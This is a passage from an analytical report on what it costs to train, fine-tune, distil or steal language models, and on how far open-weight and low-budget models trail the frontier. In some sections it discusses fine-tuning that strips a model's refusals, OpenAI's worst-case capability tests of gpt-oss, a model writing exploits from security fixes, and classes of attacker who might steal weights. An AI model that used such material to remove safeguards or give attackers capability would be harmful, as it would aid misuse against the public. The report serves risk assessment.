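The objection has limits. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the conclusions about 2023 rest on extrapolating to models thousands of times larger. Also, 1% of a frontier budget now pays for about 10^24 FLOP. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) places the main benefits of the mixture of experts in runs above roughly 10^23 FLOP, so a run on that budget is large enough to get them. The paper's tests on small models also found innovations that help at any size, with a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold.

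DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, shows that a mid-sized developer can gain a lot from methods that work best at scale without a frontier laboratory's budget. Sanderson and colleagues note that training it took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from earlier that year that performed about as well or slightly worse. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $5.6 million against $62 million. The Llama model was not especially efficient for its time, so the comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage.

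The lag formula is therefore most reliable for companies, states and wealthy groups that can spend a million dollars or more on a training run. It underestimates the lag for individuals and small volunteer projects.

### Methods that followers have not learned

An algorithm saves money only for people who know about it. OpenAI published the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of these for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods still spread as researchers change jobs, but they reach other developers later.

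The cost of such secrecy is easy to add to the formula. A follower who learns every new method d years late falls behind by a further

d × ln(algorithmic gain) ÷ ln(total gain)

years. At sixfold for algorithms and ninefold in total, a one-year delay adds about 0.8 years, so an actor with 1% of the frontier budget trails by 2.9 years instead of 2.1. Secrecy delays followers without stopping them. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that followers will keep improving as long as some progress in chips and algorithms reaches them.

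Secrecy matters more if better algorithms, rather than larger training runs, now produce most of the progress at the frontier. Kaplan argued in December 2026 that algorithms have produced most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Ho and colleagues' results slightly favor this view. On their scale, the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have produced about 0.3 units of that, with a wide margin of error from 0.1 to 0.5.

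Epoch AI, by contrast, attributes recent progress mostly to scale on its dashboard. Yet its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. A new method seems a more likely cause of that jump than bigger training runs. Part of the disagreement may be about how to attribute gains. If a method helps only in a large run, a researcher could reasonably credit the gain to either the method or the size of the run.

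Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it to find better algorithms. A follower can avoid that expense only after the results become known. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish, Kaplan's colleague at Anthropic, also expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. The companies with the best models would benefit first, and they would have strong commercial reasons to keep their findings secret.

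### Whether small budgets catch up

Gundlach and colleagues go further than the access effect in *Meek Models*, arguing that developers with small, constant budgets will end up with models nearly as good as the best, even if the leaders' spending grows exponentially. They call models trained on such budgets "meek."

The argument starts from loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A lower loss is better. Experiments have found that loss falls with training compute C roughly as

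loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computation can bring the figure below 1.7, because nobody can predict every next word. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30% of the remaining excess over 1.7, so each successive tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement.

If a follower trains with 10^24 FLOP and a leader with 10^26, the formula gives losses of 1.90 and 1.80, a gap of 0.10. Suppose compute efficiency then rises ninefold a year for both, while the leader's budget also grows 3.5-fold a year and the follower's stays fixed. If we count better algorithms as extra computation, as Gundlach and colleagues do, the gap shrinks to 0.03 after five years. By then the leader is spending more than 50,000 times as much as the follower.

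If the two start out equal, the gap first widens, then narrows as the leader's extra spending buys less and less. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that for someone who kept spending what GPT-2 cost in 2019, the gap would peak in the early to middle 2020s. With an older estimate of how loss depends on computation, the peak would come after about ten years instead of a little over three.

Their evidence from real models is more limited. They found that models with a fixed, low price per token had been catching up with the best models on a difficult set of exam questions, but this concerns the cost of using models. They had no direct data on training costs, so they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute. By that measure, the gap appeared to stay constant or even grow.

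A more basic difficulty is that a small difference in loss may matter a great deal. In the five-year example, the loss gap shrinks by more than two-thirds while the follower's delay grows from 2.1 years to almost five. The follower would seem to have nearly caught up in loss but fallen much further behind in time.

Fogelson and colleagues, including the three who wrote *Meek Models*, took up this problem in 2026. They proved that leaders and followers must eventually converge on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. They usually don't converge on a measure with no maximum. The exception is a measure that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

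They use long tasks as an example. If a model has a small chance ε of making a fatal mistake at each step, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is about

0.69 ÷ ε

A model that fails at one step in 500 can manage about 350 steps, while one that fails at one step in 1,000 can manage about 690. A buyer would hardly notice the difference on a test of single steps, where the two would score 99.8% and 99.9%, but the better model can take on projects twice as long. Halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much computation, so a leader with a much larger budget can keep this advantage.

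Loss also covers only pretraining and, as Kaplan stresses, does not depend on later reinforcement learning. Two developers could reach almost the same loss and still produce very different finished models. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They expect convergence because every model learns to imitate the same body of human text, but they are unsure what happens once models learn from their own attempts at problems.

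Recent data make the smooth curve look less certain. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022, but since February 2026 it has been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI therefore does not appear to be running into diminishing returns. However, it measured the loss on its own computer code, and the acceleration covers less than a year. If the acceleration came from methods that OpenAI has kept secret, followers would not benefit until they discovered or copied them.

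Whether convergence matters depends on what an actor wants the model for. For some uses, capability beyond a certain level adds nothing. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a person who only wants to beat human players gains nothing from a supercomputer. Fogelson and colleagues think some dangerous capabilities are similar, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. A model good enough for that task would serve an armed group even if Anthropic or the Pentagon had a better one.

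A military that expects to face another military's models is in a different position, because small advantages can decide a contest. Pilz and colleagues give the example of financial trading, where being slightly faster than everyone else can be very profitable. Finding flaws in an enemy's software before the enemy repairs them is somewhat similar. A state two years behind could lose such a contest even with a model far better than any available today, so it has reason to keep paying frontier prices after the capabilities it first wanted have become cheap.

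## Fine-tuning and distillation as cheaper routes

The prices in the last section were for training a model from random parameters, but most people who want a model of their own can start from one that is already trained. In January 2026 Moonshot, a company in Beijing, published the weights of its Kimi K2.5 model. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $9.3 million to repeat at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Anyone can download the weights for free and spend their money on adapting them.

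### Prompting a rented model

The cheapest route is to use an existing model without changing it. The user writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples or a reference document, and these apply only to that request. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026) lists the price of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, as $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words.

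A software agent that works on a hard problem for hours uses far more tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its researchers found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the next version, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000.

The model keeps nothing between requests, so the user pays for the same instructions every time. Sending 10,000 tokens of instructions with each of 10,000 requests costs $140 at GLM-5.2's price, or $26 if the provider can reuse its earlier processing of the repeated text. A prompt also can't supply a skill the model lacks. And the company hosting the model can close the account, which is a serious drawback for a group under sanctions.

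### Low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning makes the change permanent. The developer collects examples of requests with good answers, usually between a few hundred and tens of thousands, and trains the model to produce those answers. The cheapest common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them.

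Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. If W0 is one of these matrices, LoRA replaces it with

W = W0 + BA

Suppose W0 has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a correction as large as W0, but the two small matrices together contain only

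2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072

numbers, less than 1% of the original. B starts out as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts A and B and nothing else. The drawback is that every column of the correction has to be a mixture of the same 16 columns of B, which limits how much the model can change.

LoRA mainly saves memory. Full fine-tuning typically takes 16 bytes of chip memory per parameter, only two of which store the parameter itself. The rest store the latest adjustment and the running averages that guide later ones. A model with 32 billion parameters therefore needs 512 gigabytes, more than six H100s can hold. LoRA keeps those extra records only for the small matrices, so the frozen model takes up 64 gigabytes and only just fits on a single H100. The finished correction is a file of a few hundred megabytes, so one organisation can keep dozens for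 different jobs.

LoRA also saves about a third of the computation because it doesn't calculate changes to the frozen parameters. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens therefore takes about ten chip-hours and costs $20.

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning. It fell behind when the dataset contained more information than LoRA's small matrices could store.

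### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning uses the same kind of examples but adjusts every parameter. For the same model and 100 million tokens, the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 2 × 10^19 FLOP

At 35% utilisation, an H100 needs about 15 hours for this, at a cost of $30. A server with eight of them would finish in two hours.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues spent even less on chips for *s1* (2025). They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series on 1,000 worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or seven chip-hours, and cost $14. The resulting model did better at competition mathematics than o1-preview, the reasoning model OpenAI had released four months earlier. But the researchers put most of their effort into choosing the 1,000 questions from an initial 59,000, and a Google model wrote the solutions. Paying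 specialists $50 an hour to write them, at half an hour each, would have cost $25,000.

The cost of a job rises in proportion to the amount of text. The table shows the same calculation for models that use 32 billion parameters per token.

| Job | Tokens | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100 million | 2 × 10^19 | 15 | $30 |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 4 billion | 8 × 10^20 | 620 | $1,200 |
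| Continued pretraining in a specialist field | 100 billion | 2 × 10^22 | 15,000 | $31,000 |
| Continued pretraining of Kimi K2.5 | 15 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | $4.6 million |

These are prices for successful runs. A team that needs ten attempts pays ten times as much.

The largest open-weight models are also much bigger than 32 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning would need the memory of 560 H100s, which would cost about $1,100 an hour. A company could easily afford this, and so could many armed groups, but they would need a cluster and people who can run it. With LoRA, they would need a little over 70 chips.

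### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the text a stronger teacher model would write, including any reasoning the teacher shows before its answer. Strictly speaking, distillation means the student also learns the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. Commercial services rarely reveal these probabilities, so outsiders usually train on the text alone.

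Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. Generating that many tokens with a teacher model would cost $17,600 at GLM-5.2's output price, about 14 times the cost of training a 32-billion-parameter student model on them once.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models of several sizes. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on AIME (a difficult mathematics competition), MATH (easier competition problems), and GPQA (multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science).

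| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to R1 in mathematics, although R1 has 671 billion parameters in total and needs about twenty times as much memory. The students fell further behind R1 in science, which requires factual knowledge as well as reasoning. The smallest student scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA, yet it still solved most of the MATH problems. MATH scores alone would therefore greatly overstate how much of R1's ability the students retained.

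The estimated compute savings from distillation also vary widely by benchmark. In Epoch AI's comparison, the models distilled from R1 matched ordinary models that had used several times more pretraining compute on GPQA, and roughly hundreds of times more on MATH. There is little evidence that covers more subjects. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, and human judges preferred the larger model only 56% of the time, though the smaller one is noticeably worse at recalling facts.

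Epoch AI concludes from this that distillation can cut compute severalfold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. A fourfold saving would cut the cost of a $160 million run to $40 million, still more than most universities and armed groups could afford. Much larger savings are possible for an actor that wants only one narrow skill. In either case, someone must first pay to train the teacher model, and a student model that only imitates it has no obvious way to surpass it.

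### Reinforcement learning on an open-weight model

Reinforcement learning needs only problems and a way to check the answers, such as a program that runs the model's code, not a teacher model. It can improve a model beyond the examples that people or other models have written. But training can only reinforce successes if the model sometimes solves the problems, so a weak base model may learn almost nothing from hard tasks.

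DeepSeek's R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, reports that turning the company's V3 base model into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. V3 itself had cost $5.6 million, about twenty times as much. An outsider could have downloaded V3 and attempted the same thing, but would also have had to pay for experiments and staff, which the $294,000 excludes.

For small models, distillation seems to give better results for the money than large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning without a teacher to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size.

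Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, shows how far post-training can improve a strong base model. The company attributed every improvement over GLM-5.2 to this work, writing "Scaling post-training is all we did", as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

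A single test overstates the model's ability, however. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 scored about as well on an index of several cyber benchmarks as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Post-training can evidently bring a model up to the frontier on one kind of task while it still trails in the field as a whole.

### Continued pretraining

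In continued pretraining, developers resume the first stage of training with more raw text, such as a country's newspapers or a profession's technical literature, and every parameter can change. This is the best way to teach a model a large body of facts or a language it barely knows, because fine-tuning on a few thousand answers mostly changes how a model uses what it has already learned. Developers usually mix in general text so that the model doesn't lose older skills, and they need to repeat at least some of the post-training afterwards.

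Building on an existing model costs from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Moonshot said it made Kimi K2.5 by training an earlier model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. K2's original training used roughly the same number. At that scale, continued pretraining saves only about half the cost of training from scratch.

### What hostile fine-tuning added to one model

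Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals of harmful requests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that nobody controls access to an open-weight model, so its developer cannot prevent such fine-tuning.

The capabilities a hostile user can add by fine-tuning matter more than the model's obedience. OpenAI tested for such gains before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025), Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025 that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. It did slightly better than other open-weight models on some biology tests but was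 not substantially ahead overall.

OpenAI had an interest in finding that its release was safe, but its researchers had better tools and more experience than nearly any hostile group would have, so their failure to get further is informative. The finding applies only to a base model from 2025, and the same training would start from a much higher level with a 2026 model.

### How far open-weight models trail

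An adapted model depends heavily on its base, so the quality of the best open-weight model largely determines what a buyer without a pretraining budget can have. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models, measured as the number of days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

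Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. For cyber skills, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from the six to ten months it had measured earlier. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it matched only a closed one from the previous November. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but still well below the strongest closed American models.

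*How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong, helps explain the spread. It covers 17 benchmarks and divides each into score levels, usually five percentage points apart. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level and an open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several levels in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The analysis found a current lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

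The most likely reason is that open-weight developers have trained on the public questions, or on very similar ones. The private tests may exaggerate the lag a little, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. But practical work is more like a private test than a public one, since nobody has seen the questions in advance. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reports that new tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis also suggest Chinese open-weight models are weaker than earlier estimates indicated. A lag of three to ten months is a fair summary, and the upper half of that range is more relevant to a user with unfamiliar problems. These figures are measured from a closed model's release, so they don't include the time when only its developer had access.

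Even a lag of ten months is shorter than an actor with a modest budget can achieve by training from scratch. By the formula in the last section, an actor that spends $16 million on its own final training run trails the frontier by 12 to 18 months. To trail by only six months, it would need to spend $53 million to $75 million, assuming it already knows how to train such a model. A state or company with less than this gets a better model by downloading one, unless it has a reason to distrust every model available. Individuals benefit too, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

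### The accusations of distillation from Claude

The free models may depend on the closed ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. It attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

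The alleged numbers have grown since. Lawfare describes a letter to American legislators in which Anthropic linked Alibaba to 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, extends the accusations to seven Chinese developers:

| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
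| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic gave no comparable totals for the other two, MiniMax and SenseTime. The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the letter, so adding the two figures would double-count.

Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from the exchanges in the February accusation, 25 times the number needed to distil R1. These would have cost at most $2.5 million at $25 per million tokens, Anthropic's list price for Opus output early in the year. That is less than 2% of MiniMax's annual spending on research compute. If Alibaba's exchanges were about as long as MiniMax's, it collected more than a trillion tokens.

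Outsiders can't check these counts because the records belong to Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports strict export controls against China. None of the three developers named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times either. In that newspaper's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. That is true, and Anthropic acknowledges it, but its complaint is about distilling covertly and without permission, which Tian's argument does not address.

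A large number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they improved the resulting models. Denain and Wu see a possible sign of such learning in MiniMax's relatively high spending on final training runs. They also mention Andon Labs' finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 often introduces itself as Claude, but give it little weight because the web is now full of text that Claude wrote. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, thought the amount of data attributed to MiniMax could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. He also stresses that good reasoning usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which the Chinese companies would still have to do themselves.

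If distillation explains part of the short lag, closed developers have some control over that lag. They can restrict their best models to selected customers. Anthropic has done this with its Mythos models and says it has seen no attempts to distil them. A militia that fine-tunes a Qwen model may therefore depend on Alibaba for the weights and on Anthropic for some of what the model learned.

### Why developers may stop releasing weights

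Publishing a model for free does little to recover the cost of training it directly. A company may do so to win users, attract researchers or undercut a richer rival, but those reasons can disappear. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models were the way forward, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed one. The company then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Epoch AI also saw signs that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases. Baidu, by contrast, dropped its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek-R1. Companies change these policies so often that forecasts beyond a year or two are unreliable.

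Safety is becoming another reason to hold back model weights. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai at first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and delayed publishing the weights while it finished its safety work. By October, Epoch AI was listing it as an open-weight model, so the delay lasted two months at most.

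The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers the debate over open-weight releases. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says it used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach, and that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt much faster than defenders, and that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its methods within a week. Papadatos wants developers to withhold dangerous capabilities.

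If every developer stopped releasing model weights, the existing copies would remain in circulation. Their owners could keep improving them for a while with new post-training methods, as Z.ai did with an unchanged base model. But without new base models to build on, they would go from a few months behind the frontier to years behind.

### Stolen weights

An actor that can't get a closed model legally might try to steal it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues sorted possible attackers into five classes by the effort they could put into a single operation:

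| Class of attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | one person for several days | up to $1,000 |
| Professional looking for easy targets | one person for several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| Criminal syndicate or insider | ten experts for several months | up to $1 million |
| Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 people for a year | up to $10 million |
| Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people for several years | up to $1 billion |

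RAND meant these as levels for companies to defend against. They don't show what a successful theft would cost, because that depends on the company's security, which might be too weak to keep a small gang from stealing the weights or strong enough to hold off a state. Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could yet reliably keep out the highest class of attacker.

The fourth class has a budget one-sixteenth the cost of a $160 million training run, and a successful theft would yield a current frontier model. Ransomware gangs can afford operations of the third class, but few of them have the agencies' skills or patience. A thief would also need hardware to run the model. A model the size of Kimi K3, compressed to four bits per parameter, takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs at least 18 H100s, which together rent for about $36 an hour. The stolen copy would start to fall behind once its developer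 released a successor, and the thief would have to break in again, probably against better defences.

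## What nonprofits, universities and volunteer networks have trained

Several organisations with little money of their own have trained language models from scratch and published their chip counts, schedules and failures. Readers can use these records to check the cost estimates in the earlier sections and see who paid.

### EleutherAI's attempt to copy GPT-3

EleutherAI's volunteers set out in July 2020 to build a public copy of GPT-3, which OpenAI had described but not released. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning. They worked on a chat server that anyone could join.

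EleutherAI released GPT-Neo in versions of 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, then GPT-J with 6 billion and, in February 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B with 20 billion. GPT-NeoX-20B was then the largest English language model that anyone could download, but it had only about a ninth of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. EleutherAI never built a model as large as GPT-3, though Meta offered researchers one, OPT-175B, in May 2022.

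Volunteers could supply labour but not chips. Phang and colleagues thank the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, Google's TPU Research Cloud (which lends Google's AI chips to researchers), Stability AI and the investor Nat Friedman for money and computing power. The volunteers did assemble the Pile, an 800-gigabyte dataset of training text, without funding.

EleutherAI took 19 months from its founding to release GPT-NeoX-20B. By one set of published estimates, it would have released the model about two months earlier (90% interval: one to six months) if OpenAI had released its training code. A ready-made dataset and text-processing software would have saved about four weeks (one to ten weeks). Meta's larger and more experienced team would have saved only about two weeks with OpenAI's code.

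Missing code and data therefore explain about three of the 19 months. Shortages of labour and chips probably explain much of the rest. Phang and colleagues describe volunteers who lost interest or delivered work late or not at all. The group also had too little compute to test training settings at full size, so it based its settings on those OpenAI had published for GPT-3, which probably saved two weeks.

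EleutherAI later got access to chips through the US government. Biderman told US senators in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* (2023) that the group and two partners held the only major AI research grant on the government's largest supercomputer. No American university had yet trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. Biderman was asking for more public funding, but the contrast suggests that American universities lacked chips more than talent.

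### Free data and software

A group starting today would lose much less time to missing data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, gathered 25 trillion tokens from 152 public datasets, roughly a hundred times as much text as the Pile. Most of Marin's text came from a handful of other open developers. Marin still needed about 1,000 small training runs to decide how much of each kind of text to use.

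Good training software is also free. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the Allen Institute's open-source program on models of up to 1.2 trillion parameters, using 512 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Each chip performed 858 trillion useful FLOP per second. At that speed, the cluster would complete 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. These were tests of the software, and the institute has not released a 1.2-trillion-parameter model.

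Keeping the people who write such software is harder. Five of the paper's eleven authors, including Tao, state that they did the work while at the institute, which implies they have since left.

### Fully open models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The model is fully open, meaning that Ai2 released its training data and code as well as its weights. Ettinger and colleagues put its cost at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour.

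Their schedule allows a check on the cost formula. The main phase of pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens, so it took

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

and used about 977,000 chip-hours, including restarts after crashes. That implies a utilisation of about 30%, near the top of the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. But this phase accounts for only about $2 million of the bill. The remainder paid for the later stages, repeated post-training runs and idle chips, so a developer who budgets only for the main phase will run short.

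The table shows the percentage of questions that four models answered correctly. Olmo 3.1 is a version of Olmo with additional reinforcement learning. K2-V2 comes from the open research project LLM360, and Apertus comes from Swiss public research institutions. Alibaba's Qwen 3 has open weights but is not fully open.

| Test | Olmo 3.1, 32 billion | K2-V2, 70 billion | Apertus, 70 billion | Qwen 3, 32 billion |
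|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 96.2% | 94.5% | 36.2% | 95.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3% | 78.4% | 9.7% | 90.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5% | 64.0% | 27.9% | 67.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4% | 88.4% | 70.2% | 88.8% |

Ai2's Olmo 3 matched Alibaba's model in mathematics but not in science or programming. Apertus did far worse than Olmo 3 despite having twice as many parameters. Much of that difference probably comes from post-training, since Ai2's previous 32-billion-parameter model, which lacked Olmo 3's training in long reasoning, scored only 49.2% on MATH.

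Ai2's latest language models, the Olmicro series, are much smaller, ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 released them in November 2026 for studying how models learn.

### Marin's run on donated chips

The most ambitious recent nonprofit model is Marin 535B-A23B, which has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that it finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) gives the planned computation as about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is two-thirds of what DeepSeek-R1 took and a 37th of a 10^26 FLOP run.

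Marin used 768 GB200 chips for about 80 days, or 1.5 million chip-hours. A GB200 can in theory do the work of about two and a half H100s, so renting the same capacity in H100s at $2 an hour would cost about $7 million. The cost formula with 35% utilisation gives $4.3 million. The difference implies that Marin's utilisation was about 20%. Dial recalls that the team asked every week whether another week of tuning would gain more than launching immediately. The team had a December deadline and new hardware. Hall (2026) says in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team had to move all its software from Google's chips to Nvidia's.

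The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang donated the chips for Marin's 535 billion parameter model, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Open Athena, a nonprofit, employs the engineers. Google lent the chips for Marin's earlier models, which had 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, for free.

Until 2025 Marin had one full-time employee. That was enough to train the 8-billion-parameter model, which equalled or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests. The 32-billion-parameter run used spare chips that Google could reclaim at any time, and it became unstable partway through. The team rescued the run, but Hall concluded that Marin could go no further with one employee and borrowed machines. Marin now has ten full-time staff.

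Marin still has to post-train its large model, so its smaller model, Snowball, gives a better idea of the quality Marin can reach. Snowball has 67 billion parameters, uses 2 billion per token and took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain. At 35% utilisation, that would cost about $200,000. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) rates Snowball level with OpenAI's gpt-oss from August 2025, and nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

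This is better than the lag formula predicts. Snowball's budget was 1/800 that of a 10^26 FLOP run, so by the formula it should trail the frontier by three to four and a half years. The comparison is loose, because gpt-oss was never OpenAI's best model and Marin chose the tests used for the rating. But a newcomer can also train on text written by stronger models, which the formula doesn't include.

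Some governments pay for comparable models directly. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists Falcon-H1, a 34-billion-parameter model from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi. Its 18 trillion training tokens imply 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $6 million at 35% utilisation. Singapore's national AI programme built its SEA-LION models more cheaply by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama further on 200 billion tokens and a set of Southeast Asian and English instructions. This took about 76,000 chip-hours, worth roughly $150,000.

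### How machines can train a model over the internet

A group with no patron could instead pool computers owned by many different people. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from large companies' training across several of their own data centres, which have fast private links. The same methods help with both. Google wants them partly so that training can survive hardware failures, the subject of *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

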